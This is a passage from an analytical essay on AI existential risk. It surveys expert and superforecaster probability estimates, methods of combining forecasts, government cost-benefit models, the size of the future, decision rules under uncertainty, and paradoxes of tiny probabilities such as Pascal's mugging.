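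The largest survey so far avoids much of this problem. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to everyone who had recently published at six leading AI venues. In October 2023, 2,778 of them answered, about 15% of those contacted. The researchers kept the three claims apart:

- **Human-level AI.** The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year earlier the date had been 2060.
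- **A sudden jump.** The median answer gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty years.
- **Catastrophe.** One group of 1,321 estimated the chance that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

These 1,321 answers varied widely around the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models probably learned their figure from published polls, so their agreement adds nothing to the evidence.

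Small changes in wording made a large difference to the dates. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. A different group answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. A narrower outcome can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it, but 51% of this group gave it at least 10%, compared with 47% for the broader question. (That gap is small enough to be chance.)

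The researchers also judged timing poorly in at least one field, mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. By 2026, AI had solved several such problems. The survey's dates are now mainly of historical interest, and its estimate of the chance of catastrophe comes from people who expected slower progress than has occurred. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, wrote in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that it had run another round in 2024 and would publish the results soon.

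Survey answers depend on who is asked at least as much as on how they are asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of an event at Harvard, asked nearly the same question before the event began, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. People who worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event, so this result is weak evidence of what experts or the public believe.

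### Asking people with a forecasting record

Few AI researchers have any record as forecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, therefore brought in superforecasters, people who had predicted short-term events unusually well. They and a group of experts made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, Grace and colleagues give medians of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

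The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their low figure seriously, but they earned it on questions whose answers could be checked within a year or two. That record doesn't show that they can tell a 0.4% risk over eight decades from a 4% one.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In spring 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that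 happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Such a system would fall short of superintelligence, but it could do most of the research needed to build it.

The panel's next survey, in May and June, covered catastrophes in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

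| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% |

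The 2026 figures depend on how fast AI progresses, so comparing them with the others requires a probability for each scenario. A reader who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and treats everything else as slow gets 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. The estimates also cover different outcomes. Humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, and it could permanently lose power to AI without anyone dying. Other exercises use "catastrophic" more loosely. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for each of several sources, including inequality and unemployment.

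A forecast of what a panel will agree on can be mistaken for the probability of the outcome itself. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel, it presented some answers as the chance that an outcome would happen, although it had asked what panelists would later say. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate might still have expected 28% of the others to call it slow. In the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader who had criticised the error thanked the institute for correcting it.

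Even the format of an answer can greatly change the estimate. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a forum post, describes an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%, while those who answered in the form "1 in X" gave a figure of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues report a similar gap in lay people's answers about AI, and note that estimates were much lower when people saw the odds of other rare events as examples. Most people evidently have no settled opinion about such a risk, so their answers depend on how the question is asked.

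### Combining people who disagree

Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.1%. The ordinary average is about 5%. Some statisticians would use the geometric mean of the odds instead. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying the odds and taking the square root gives

√(1/9 × 1/999) ≈ 1/95,

which is a probability of about 1%. The same two opinions therefore give either 5% or 1%, depending on the method.

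The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The ordinary average of the two is 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

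The ordinary average is not sensitive enough to how low the lower figure is. If the second forecaster said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the average with 10% would still be about 5%. The geometric mean of the odds is too sensitive, and would fall to about 1 in 95,000. One overconfident sceptic can outweigh everybody else, and a single answer of exactly zero makes the result zero.

The better choice depends on why people disagree. If they all understand the problem about equally well and their estimates are only too high or too low by a random multiple, the geometric mean is reasonable. If a reader thinks one group understands the problem and the other has made a basic mistake, but doesn't know which, the ordinary average is better, weighted by how much the reader trusts each group. This is for the same reason that the argument-error formula adds its two cases. The split between 20% and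 0.12% looks more like a basic mistake by one side than like random error. Even a reader who trusts the sceptics nine times as much as the concerned group gets about 2%, nearly all of it from the chance that the concerned group is right.

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* applies the geometric approach to a chain of steps, letting the probability of each step vary over a wide range. Its best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and it concludes that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. Bates argues that the arithmetic mean is misleading when uncertainty is this wide. That is true for describing a typical case, but not for making a decision. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2% has a credence of about 10% in catastrophe, even though half of the possibilities are close to zero. In the discussion of the essay, Bates accepted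 that there was a reasonable argument for using the arithmetic mean too.

Multiplying medians can also give a misleading result. Suppose three forecasters each estimate the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence and the chance of catastrophe if somebody does. The first says 90% and 10%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 10% and 90%. The median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the two medians gives 25%. But the forecasters' own overall estimates are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Beard and colleagues warn against combining group medians this way, so multiplying the panel's 80% for general AI by a median from another survey would not reliably give the experts' opinion.

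### Should these numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. Their paper, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, has a subtitle that describes speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They point out that governments have to set priorities and don't spend much time on the risk of alien invasion. In their view, a probability can be trusted if it is based on a record of similar events, but there is no such record for AI. It can also be based on a well-tested theory, as when astronomers calculate an asteroid's path, but what happens with AI depends on people as well as physics. They conclude that only personal judgement remains, and that expressing it as a number gives it unearned authority.

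They also doubt that anyone can show skill at forecasting rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% chance. If those estimates are correct, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens. If the real chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will. So if none happens, that is only weak evidence that the estimates were far too high, and for human extinction there won't be a hundred outcomes to check.

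Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that assigning probabilities even to events like these is useful and can help with policy. Hickman worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, which has an interest in that conclusion, but Carlsmith makes the same point from outside the forecasting business. He argues that if people care about the future and can influence it, their actions will often amount to bets about it, whether or not they state any odds.

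For example, a homeowner who refuses to guess the probability of a fire still has to decide whether to buy fire insurance. One who turns it down to save money is acting as if the chance were below the break-even point of 1 in 2,000. A government that does nothing about AI is in a similar position, although it might also have decided that the available measures wouldn't work.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments don't need a precise figure, because they can choose policies that help across a wide range of possible levels of risk. This is good advice where such policies exist, but it doesn't help with hard cases such as delaying a powerful model, which would be wise at one level of risk and wasteful at another. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restrictive policies justified only by high estimates of the risk would probably increase that risk. This is also a judgement about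 the probability of an unprecedented event, so it deserves the same suspicion as the forecasts they criticise.

There is some evidence that forecasts about AI are better than guesswork, at least in the short run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Predicting a test score a year ahead is much easier than predicting the fate of humanity, but the result weakens the idea that people who worry about AI misunderstand what it can do.

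Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure like 5% shouldn't settle a policy question alone. Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10, but warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* argues that even this margin seems too narrow, and that it isn't clear whether the figure includes deliberate misuse. A wide range for a clearly defined risk is more useful to a government than a single number that leaves the risk undefined.

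### Whether "low probability" is a fair label

The expert panel gave an 80% chance that a system will outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work this century. It would be strange to give only a few percent to anything more capable, so it is wrong to describe superintelligence itself as "low probability". A sudden arrival is less likely. In 2023, researchers gave a two-year jump a 10% chance, but that was before the acceleration of 2026.

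The label "unlikely" is more defensible for existential catastrophe, since most of those surveyed think it fits, but it covers a huge range of probabilities. Dar and colleagues' main bound on the risk from ten years of collisions at RHIC was 2 × 10^-8. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI, 0.38%, is the lowest in the table and still about 190,000 times as high. Many AI researchers give 10% or more, and some prominent ones, including Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, issued much starker warnings in 2026.

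A reader without special knowledge could reasonably put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century at anywhere from about 1% to 20%. Going far below 1% would require great confidence that the concerned experts are wrong, and nobody has an argument strong enough to support that. Giving the range, the outcome and the date is clearer than calling the risk "low", because most people would call a 1% chance of rain low, but few would call a 1% chance of dying in an operation negligible.

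## Weighing the probability against the stakes

The value of an effort to reduce a risk depends on how far it lowers the probability. Cutting a 1% risk of a catastrophe to 0.9% does ten times as much good as cutting a 20% risk of the same catastrophe to 19.99%. There is therefore good reason to spend money on a 0.1% risk if a cheap measure would halve it, but no reason to spend money on a 20% risk that nobody can lower.

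Suppose a programme lowers the chance that everyone in the United States dies in a catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. About 340 million people live there, so the programme saves 0.001 × 340 million = 340,000 lives in expectation. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise makes no difference.

To compare expected deaths with a cost in dollars, governments use the value of a statistical life, which puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies estimate the value at roughly $10 million, mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. At that price, 340,000 lives are worth $3.4 trillion.

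By the same arithmetic, a $100 billion programme pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 1 in 34,000. The original risk matters only because it limits the possible reduction, since a risk of 0.05% cannot be lowered by 0.1 percentage points.

The method works only for small changes in risk. Pricing all 340 million lives this way gives $3.4 quadrillion, which nobody could pay because it is more than 100 times what the country produces in a year.

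### A cost-benefit test for governments

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this test to nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they choose cautious figures at most steps:

1. A set of measures, including prototype vaccines, early detection of new germs and research on AI safety, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
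2. The measures would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Fewer than 9 billion people are alive, so a global catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
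5. The government pays at the start of the decade and gets the benefit at the end. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The measures pass the test even without counting future generations. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. With figures that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

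The argument depends most on step 2, which is a judgement rather than a calculation. Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates, which imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. On their cautious figures, the measures break even if they remove one-thirtieth of that risk. If the true risk is a tenth as large, the measures have to remove a third of it to break even, and it is much harder to believe that they would.

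Their result also supports spending on AI less directly than it seems, because of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, about $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI. The pandemic measures may be worthwhile even without forecasting anything unprecedented. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so it is worth paying $32 billion a year to cut the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. The AI measures have no such precedent to justify them, but they are cheap. On the same cautious figures, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000.

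### How much of national income to spend

The economist Charles Jones gets much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

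In his model, a person who cares only about their own life decides how much to spend on safety each year for ten years. At the end of that time, a single extinction risk either comes true or passes. Without any spending, the risk is 1%. Money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. If D is the total spent, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

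1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^D).

Jones calculates that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which makes D 1.58 and lowers the risk to 0.67%. He also ran ten million simulations with other values. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these figures. If the person cares even modestly about them, the 15.8% rises to 29.5%.

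The 15.8% looks wrong, though. Spending that share of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, but lowering the risk of death from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the March 2025 draft counts ten years of spending in the risk calculation but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. If the cost includes all ten years, the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best choice at Jones's central values is to spend nothing.

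Safety spending could still be worthwhile, because those central values are very pessimistic estimates of what money can do. In the formula above, $400 billion lowers the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect their measures to achieve for the same sum. The two papers give similar values for safety, but their estimates of how much safety money can buy differ about twentyfold, and neither has data on that.

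### The size of the future

Many people think the worst thing about extinction is that it would prevent all later generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought that killing the last 1% made a much greater difference, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and could last another billion.

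In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom calculates the value of a small reduction in risk. If a billion people can live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, the future holds 10^16 lives. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save an expected 100 million lives. If most future minds run on computers, the future could hold 10^52 lives. Bostrom therefore suggests that people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he calls maxipok.

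His argument assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, even if present choices determine whether it occurs at all. Many people reject these assumptions. Shulman and Thornley add that the argument would justify too much for a democracy to use it, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for things like sealed underground colonies. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects maxipok even for people who put the far future first, arguing that they have many other projects of similar value.

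Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts Bostrom's values for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. Thorstad points out that the future holds 10^16 lives only if humanity survives ten million centuries. For the chance of that to reach even 10^-8, existential risk has to be below about two in a million in every century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% for this century. So a seemingly tiny reduction in total risk would require an enormous fall in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody alive today can influence.

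Suppose instead that the risk is 20% in every century, and that 10 billion people live in each. If humanity survives this century, it can expect five centuries, counting this one, or 50 billion lives. An effort that cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18% therefore gains 0.02 × 50 billion, or 1 billion lives. If the risk is 1% in every century, surviving this one gives humanity an expected hundred centuries, or a trillion lives, and cutting this century's risk from 1% to 0.9% again gains 1 billion. When the risk is lower, cutting it by a tenth removes less risk, but the expected future is proportionally longer, so the gain is the same.

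A billion lives is still a great many, but a correction of this size can change which projects are worth funding. Thorstad redid the estimates for a published proposal to spend $250 billion on lowering biological risk by 1%. In one of the proposal's models, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the total risk is 20% per century and the spending affects only this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

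Thorstad also argues that the future population may be small because birth rates are falling. If they settle at 1.66 children per woman, one projection gives only 20 to 30 billion future births in total. This is his least convincing point, since nobody can forecast birth rates many centuries ahead.

The best reply to Thorstad is that the risk may fall. If it is 20% this century and one in a million per century afterwards, humanity can expect to last about a million centuries if it survives this one, and cutting this century's risk to 18% gains an expected 200 trillion lives. Thorstad accepts that such large numbers depend on this "time of perils" hypothesis, which he doubts. Superintelligence could make the hypothesis true, by protecting people from other dangers, or false, by creating new ones. Governments can justify Shulman and Thornley's measures without settling this, because the measures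 benefit people alive now.

### When research is worthwhile and a halt is not

Examining a risk costs much less than stopping the activity that causes it, so it makes sense at much lower probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and halting an AI project would certainly prevent it but cost $5 trillion in lost benefits. Halting is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. At 1%, the expected loss from going ahead is $1 trillion, so halting would be a mistake.

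Now suppose researchers can spend $10 billion to study the system first. Their study has an 80% chance of raising an alarm if the system is dangerous and a 5% chance if it is safe.

- The chance of an alarm is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.75%.
- After an alarm, the chance that the system is dangerous is 0.008 / 0.0575, or about 14%, so the project should halt.
- Without an alarm, the chance is about 0.2%, so the project should go ahead.

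Under this plan, the expected cost of halts is 0.0575 × $5 trillion, or $288 billion, and most of the halts would be needless. Dangers the study misses add 0.002 × $100 trillion, or $200 billion. The total expected cost is $488 billion, compared with $1 trillion without the study, so the study is worth $512 billion, about fifty times its price.

Information is valuable only if it can change a decision. If the initial chance of danger is 0.1%, an alarm from the study raises it only to 1.6%, still too low to justify a halt. The project should go ahead whatever the study finds, so the study is worthless. With these numbers, the study is worth its price once the initial chance is above about 0.34%. Anyone who puts the chance between 0.34% and 5% should therefore pay for the research and oppose an immediate halt.

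*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a more detailed model of this kind. A developer has a system whose chance of causing catastrophe could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Safety work gradually lowers that chance, and the developer runs a new test each time it falls by another fifth. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, which works better than any launch date chosen in advance. Bostrom stresses that the tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

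Someone also has to be able to stop the project after an alarm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For AI, a government might secure that option by training inspectors and legislating emergency powers now, and decide later whether to use them.

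### What a delay would cost

The $5 trillion in the example was invented, but delay could lead to real deaths. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would immediately prevent all these deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the AI would at first prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of more than 0.075 points would be enough.

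*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) studies the same trade-off in terms of income. It supposes that AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-off chance of killing everyone. The risk worth taking depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can rise without limit. If γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing has a ceiling. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

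| γ | 10% growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite income hardly raises the acceptable risk, because 10% growth already brings people close to the most utility that income can provide. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more, because extra years of life directly offset the risk of dying.

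The figures in the last column are high partly because the choice is between using the AI now and never using it. Someone who would accept a 29% risk rather than never have the technology might still wait two years if that cut the risk to 5%. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better while the risk can still be lowered.

Bostrom (2026) begins by comparing life expectancy with and without superintelligence. People now have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If launching it had a probability x of killing everyone, it would still raise life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 was more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

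Few people would take a 97% chance of dying today for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, so life expectancy is a poor guide to what they want. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that success would bring a cure for ageing. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk of death would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting and a preference for safer gambles. Under many sets of assumptions, the best plan becomes to develop the technology quickly and then pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years, while researchers work on the actual system. He counts only people alive today, unlike in his argument from the size of the future. Counting later generations equally would favour longer delays, because they would lose everything in a catastrophe but little from a late start.

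### Rules that do without probabilities

Some people would rather not base such decisions on probabilities that nobody can estimate well. The best-known alternative is the precautionary principle, which has influenced laws around the world. Its strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk, and calls for regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

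Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this version is "literally paralyzing", because it forbids inaction as well as action. The principle forbids building a superintelligence, which might kill everyone, but it also forbids a ban, which might leave people to die of diseases that the AI could have cured. In practice, people who use the principle usually look at the risks of only one option.

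In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein later defended a narrower rule, that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. His reasons are that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and that sometimes nobody knows the probabilities at all. The rule is most useful when the precaution is cheap and safe, such as testing an AI system for a few weeks before release. It is much less helpful when the precaution might also be disastrous.

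Two other rules, maximin and minimax regret, use only a list of possible results. In this invented example, higher numbers are better:

| Option | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test first | 80 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst result, which here is to halt. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result possible in the same circumstances. For example, halting has a regret of 100 if the AI turns out to be safe. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is to test first.

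By expected value, going ahead is best if the chance of danger is below about 2%, testing is best from there to about 62%, and halting is best above that. Under maximin, halting would still be best if the chance of danger were one in a trillion. Maximin is a sensible rule when the worst case is much worse than the other outcomes, provided that choosing the safe option means giving up little.

Maximin also fails when every option has the same worst case. Bostrom's example is the collapse of empty space, which could destroy the Earth whatever anyone does. Maximin would then mean choosing whatever is best if the end is near, so everyone ought to start partying, which Bostrom considers implausible.

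Minimax regret avoids some of this, because a disaster that no option can prevent causes no regret. It tends to favour compromises, which is useful when a reasonable middle course exists. But adding an option that the rule would not select can change which option it does select. Suppose a fourth option scores −100 if the AI is safe and 100 if it is dangerous. Its greatest regret is 200, so the rule does not select it. Adding it raises the greatest regret from testing to 150, while the greatest regret from halting stays at 100, so the rule now selects halting.

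Both rules also require someone to decide which outcomes to include in the table, and leaving out a far-fetched one means judging it too improbable to matter.

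## When the probability is very small

Calculating expected value leads to sensible conclusions about house fires and pandemics, but to much stranger ones when a probability is tiny and the potential stakes have no limit.

The standard example comes from *Pascal's Mugging*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets denote repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

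Nobody should believe the stranger's threat, but it is hard to justify a probability low enough to make the expected number of victims small. Even a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters is too high, because multiplying 3^^^^3 by it hardly changes 3^^^^3. In the formal version of Occam's razor that Yudkowsky discusses, a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer. But 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to describe, so the stranger can add enormously to the number of victims while barely lengthening his threat. The stakes therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky would refuse to pay, but he could not say which rule justified refusing, and he worried that an AI built to maximise expected value would pay.

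Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells the story with smaller numbers and the mathematician Blaise Pascal as the victim. The mugger first offers to bring back double the contents of Pascal's wallet tomorrow, and when Pascal refuses, he offers ten times the contents. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that he would keep that promise. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal thinks it much less likely, since the man probably doesn't have that much money. Ordinary swindles fail for this reason, because the promise becomes less credible as it grows. So the mugger claims magical powers that could deliver any amount of happiness. Pascal gives a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true and that the mugger will keep his word. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it:

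10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 days.

Pascal hands over the wallet. He would have done so even if he had thought the mugger less likely to keep his promise, because the mugger could have promised more. If the wallet is worth c and Pascal assigns any probability p above zero to the mugger keeping his promise, a promise of more than c/p has a higher expected value than the wallet.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's post replied that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. But with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, the two chances would have to be almost exactly equal to cancel out, and a threat is at least slight evidence about what the person making it will do.

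In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer without claiming any magical powers. He appeals instead to the size of humanity's future and the tiny chance that an everyday act affects it. If the future could hold 10^52 lives, and buying the pint has a 10^-40 chance of preventing extinction, the pint saves a trillion lives in expectation. People also use similar reasoning seriously. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises a blogger who argued that a one in a trillion chance of a future with vastly more than 10^52 minds would outweigh the 10^52 figure itself. When a calculation includes such numbers, the possibilities that people know least about determine the result.

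### The devil's trades

It is easy to refuse the mugger, but hard to find an acceptable rule that permits refusing. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why with a story about a dying woman who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and otherwise nothing. He then keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

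| Exchanges | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every exchange looks like a bargain, but a woman who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. The paradox comes from three claims that all seem true:

1. A large enough increase in a payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
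2. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. Some sure goods are better than a sufficiently tiny chance of anything larger.

The first claim implies that each ticket is better than the one before, provided the payoff rises enough. The second, which philosophers call transitivity, then implies that the last ticket is better than the first, however small its chance of winning. That contradicts the third claim, so everyone has to give up at least one of the three.

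If we give up transitivity, the woman can prefer each ticket to the one before and still prefer the first to the last. The devil could then charge her a small fee for each exchange, and another for swapping the last ticket for the first, leaving her with her original ticket and less money. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave this option aside.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it gives up the first claim. They illustrate the drawback with a raffle that has a 10% chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to upgrade the machine so that, if it starts, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving only 999. The next upgrade raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 upgrades, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than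 the original machine, even though each upgrade multiplied the lives saved by ten in 99% of the cases where the machine starts and saved only one fewer life in the rest.

Someone who gives up the third claim is reckless, in Beckstead and Thomas's terms. Most other philosophers call this view fanaticism.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bed nets and save one person from malaria for certain, or fund speculative research that has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson's intuition favours the bed nets, but he distrusts it because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the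 chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000.

His better arguments concern things that nobody can affect. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* gives a simple version, which we can illustrate with four possible states of the world. A safe option saves one life, and a risky one has a 28% chance of saving four. Somebody on a distant planet will save between zero and three lives, whatever we choose.

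| State | Chance | Safe | Risky | Distant planet | Safe + planet | Risky + planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 24% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 24% | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 24% | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Each total from 1 to 4 has at least a 24% chance under both options. The remaining 4% goes to a total of 1 under the safe option and to a total of 4 under the risky one. So the risky option gives a better overall total, whatever anyone's attitude to risk. If events on a planet we can't affect are irrelevant to our choice, the risky option must also be better without the planet. The same construction works for a one in a billion chance of saving slightly more than a billion lives, and for any smaller chance.

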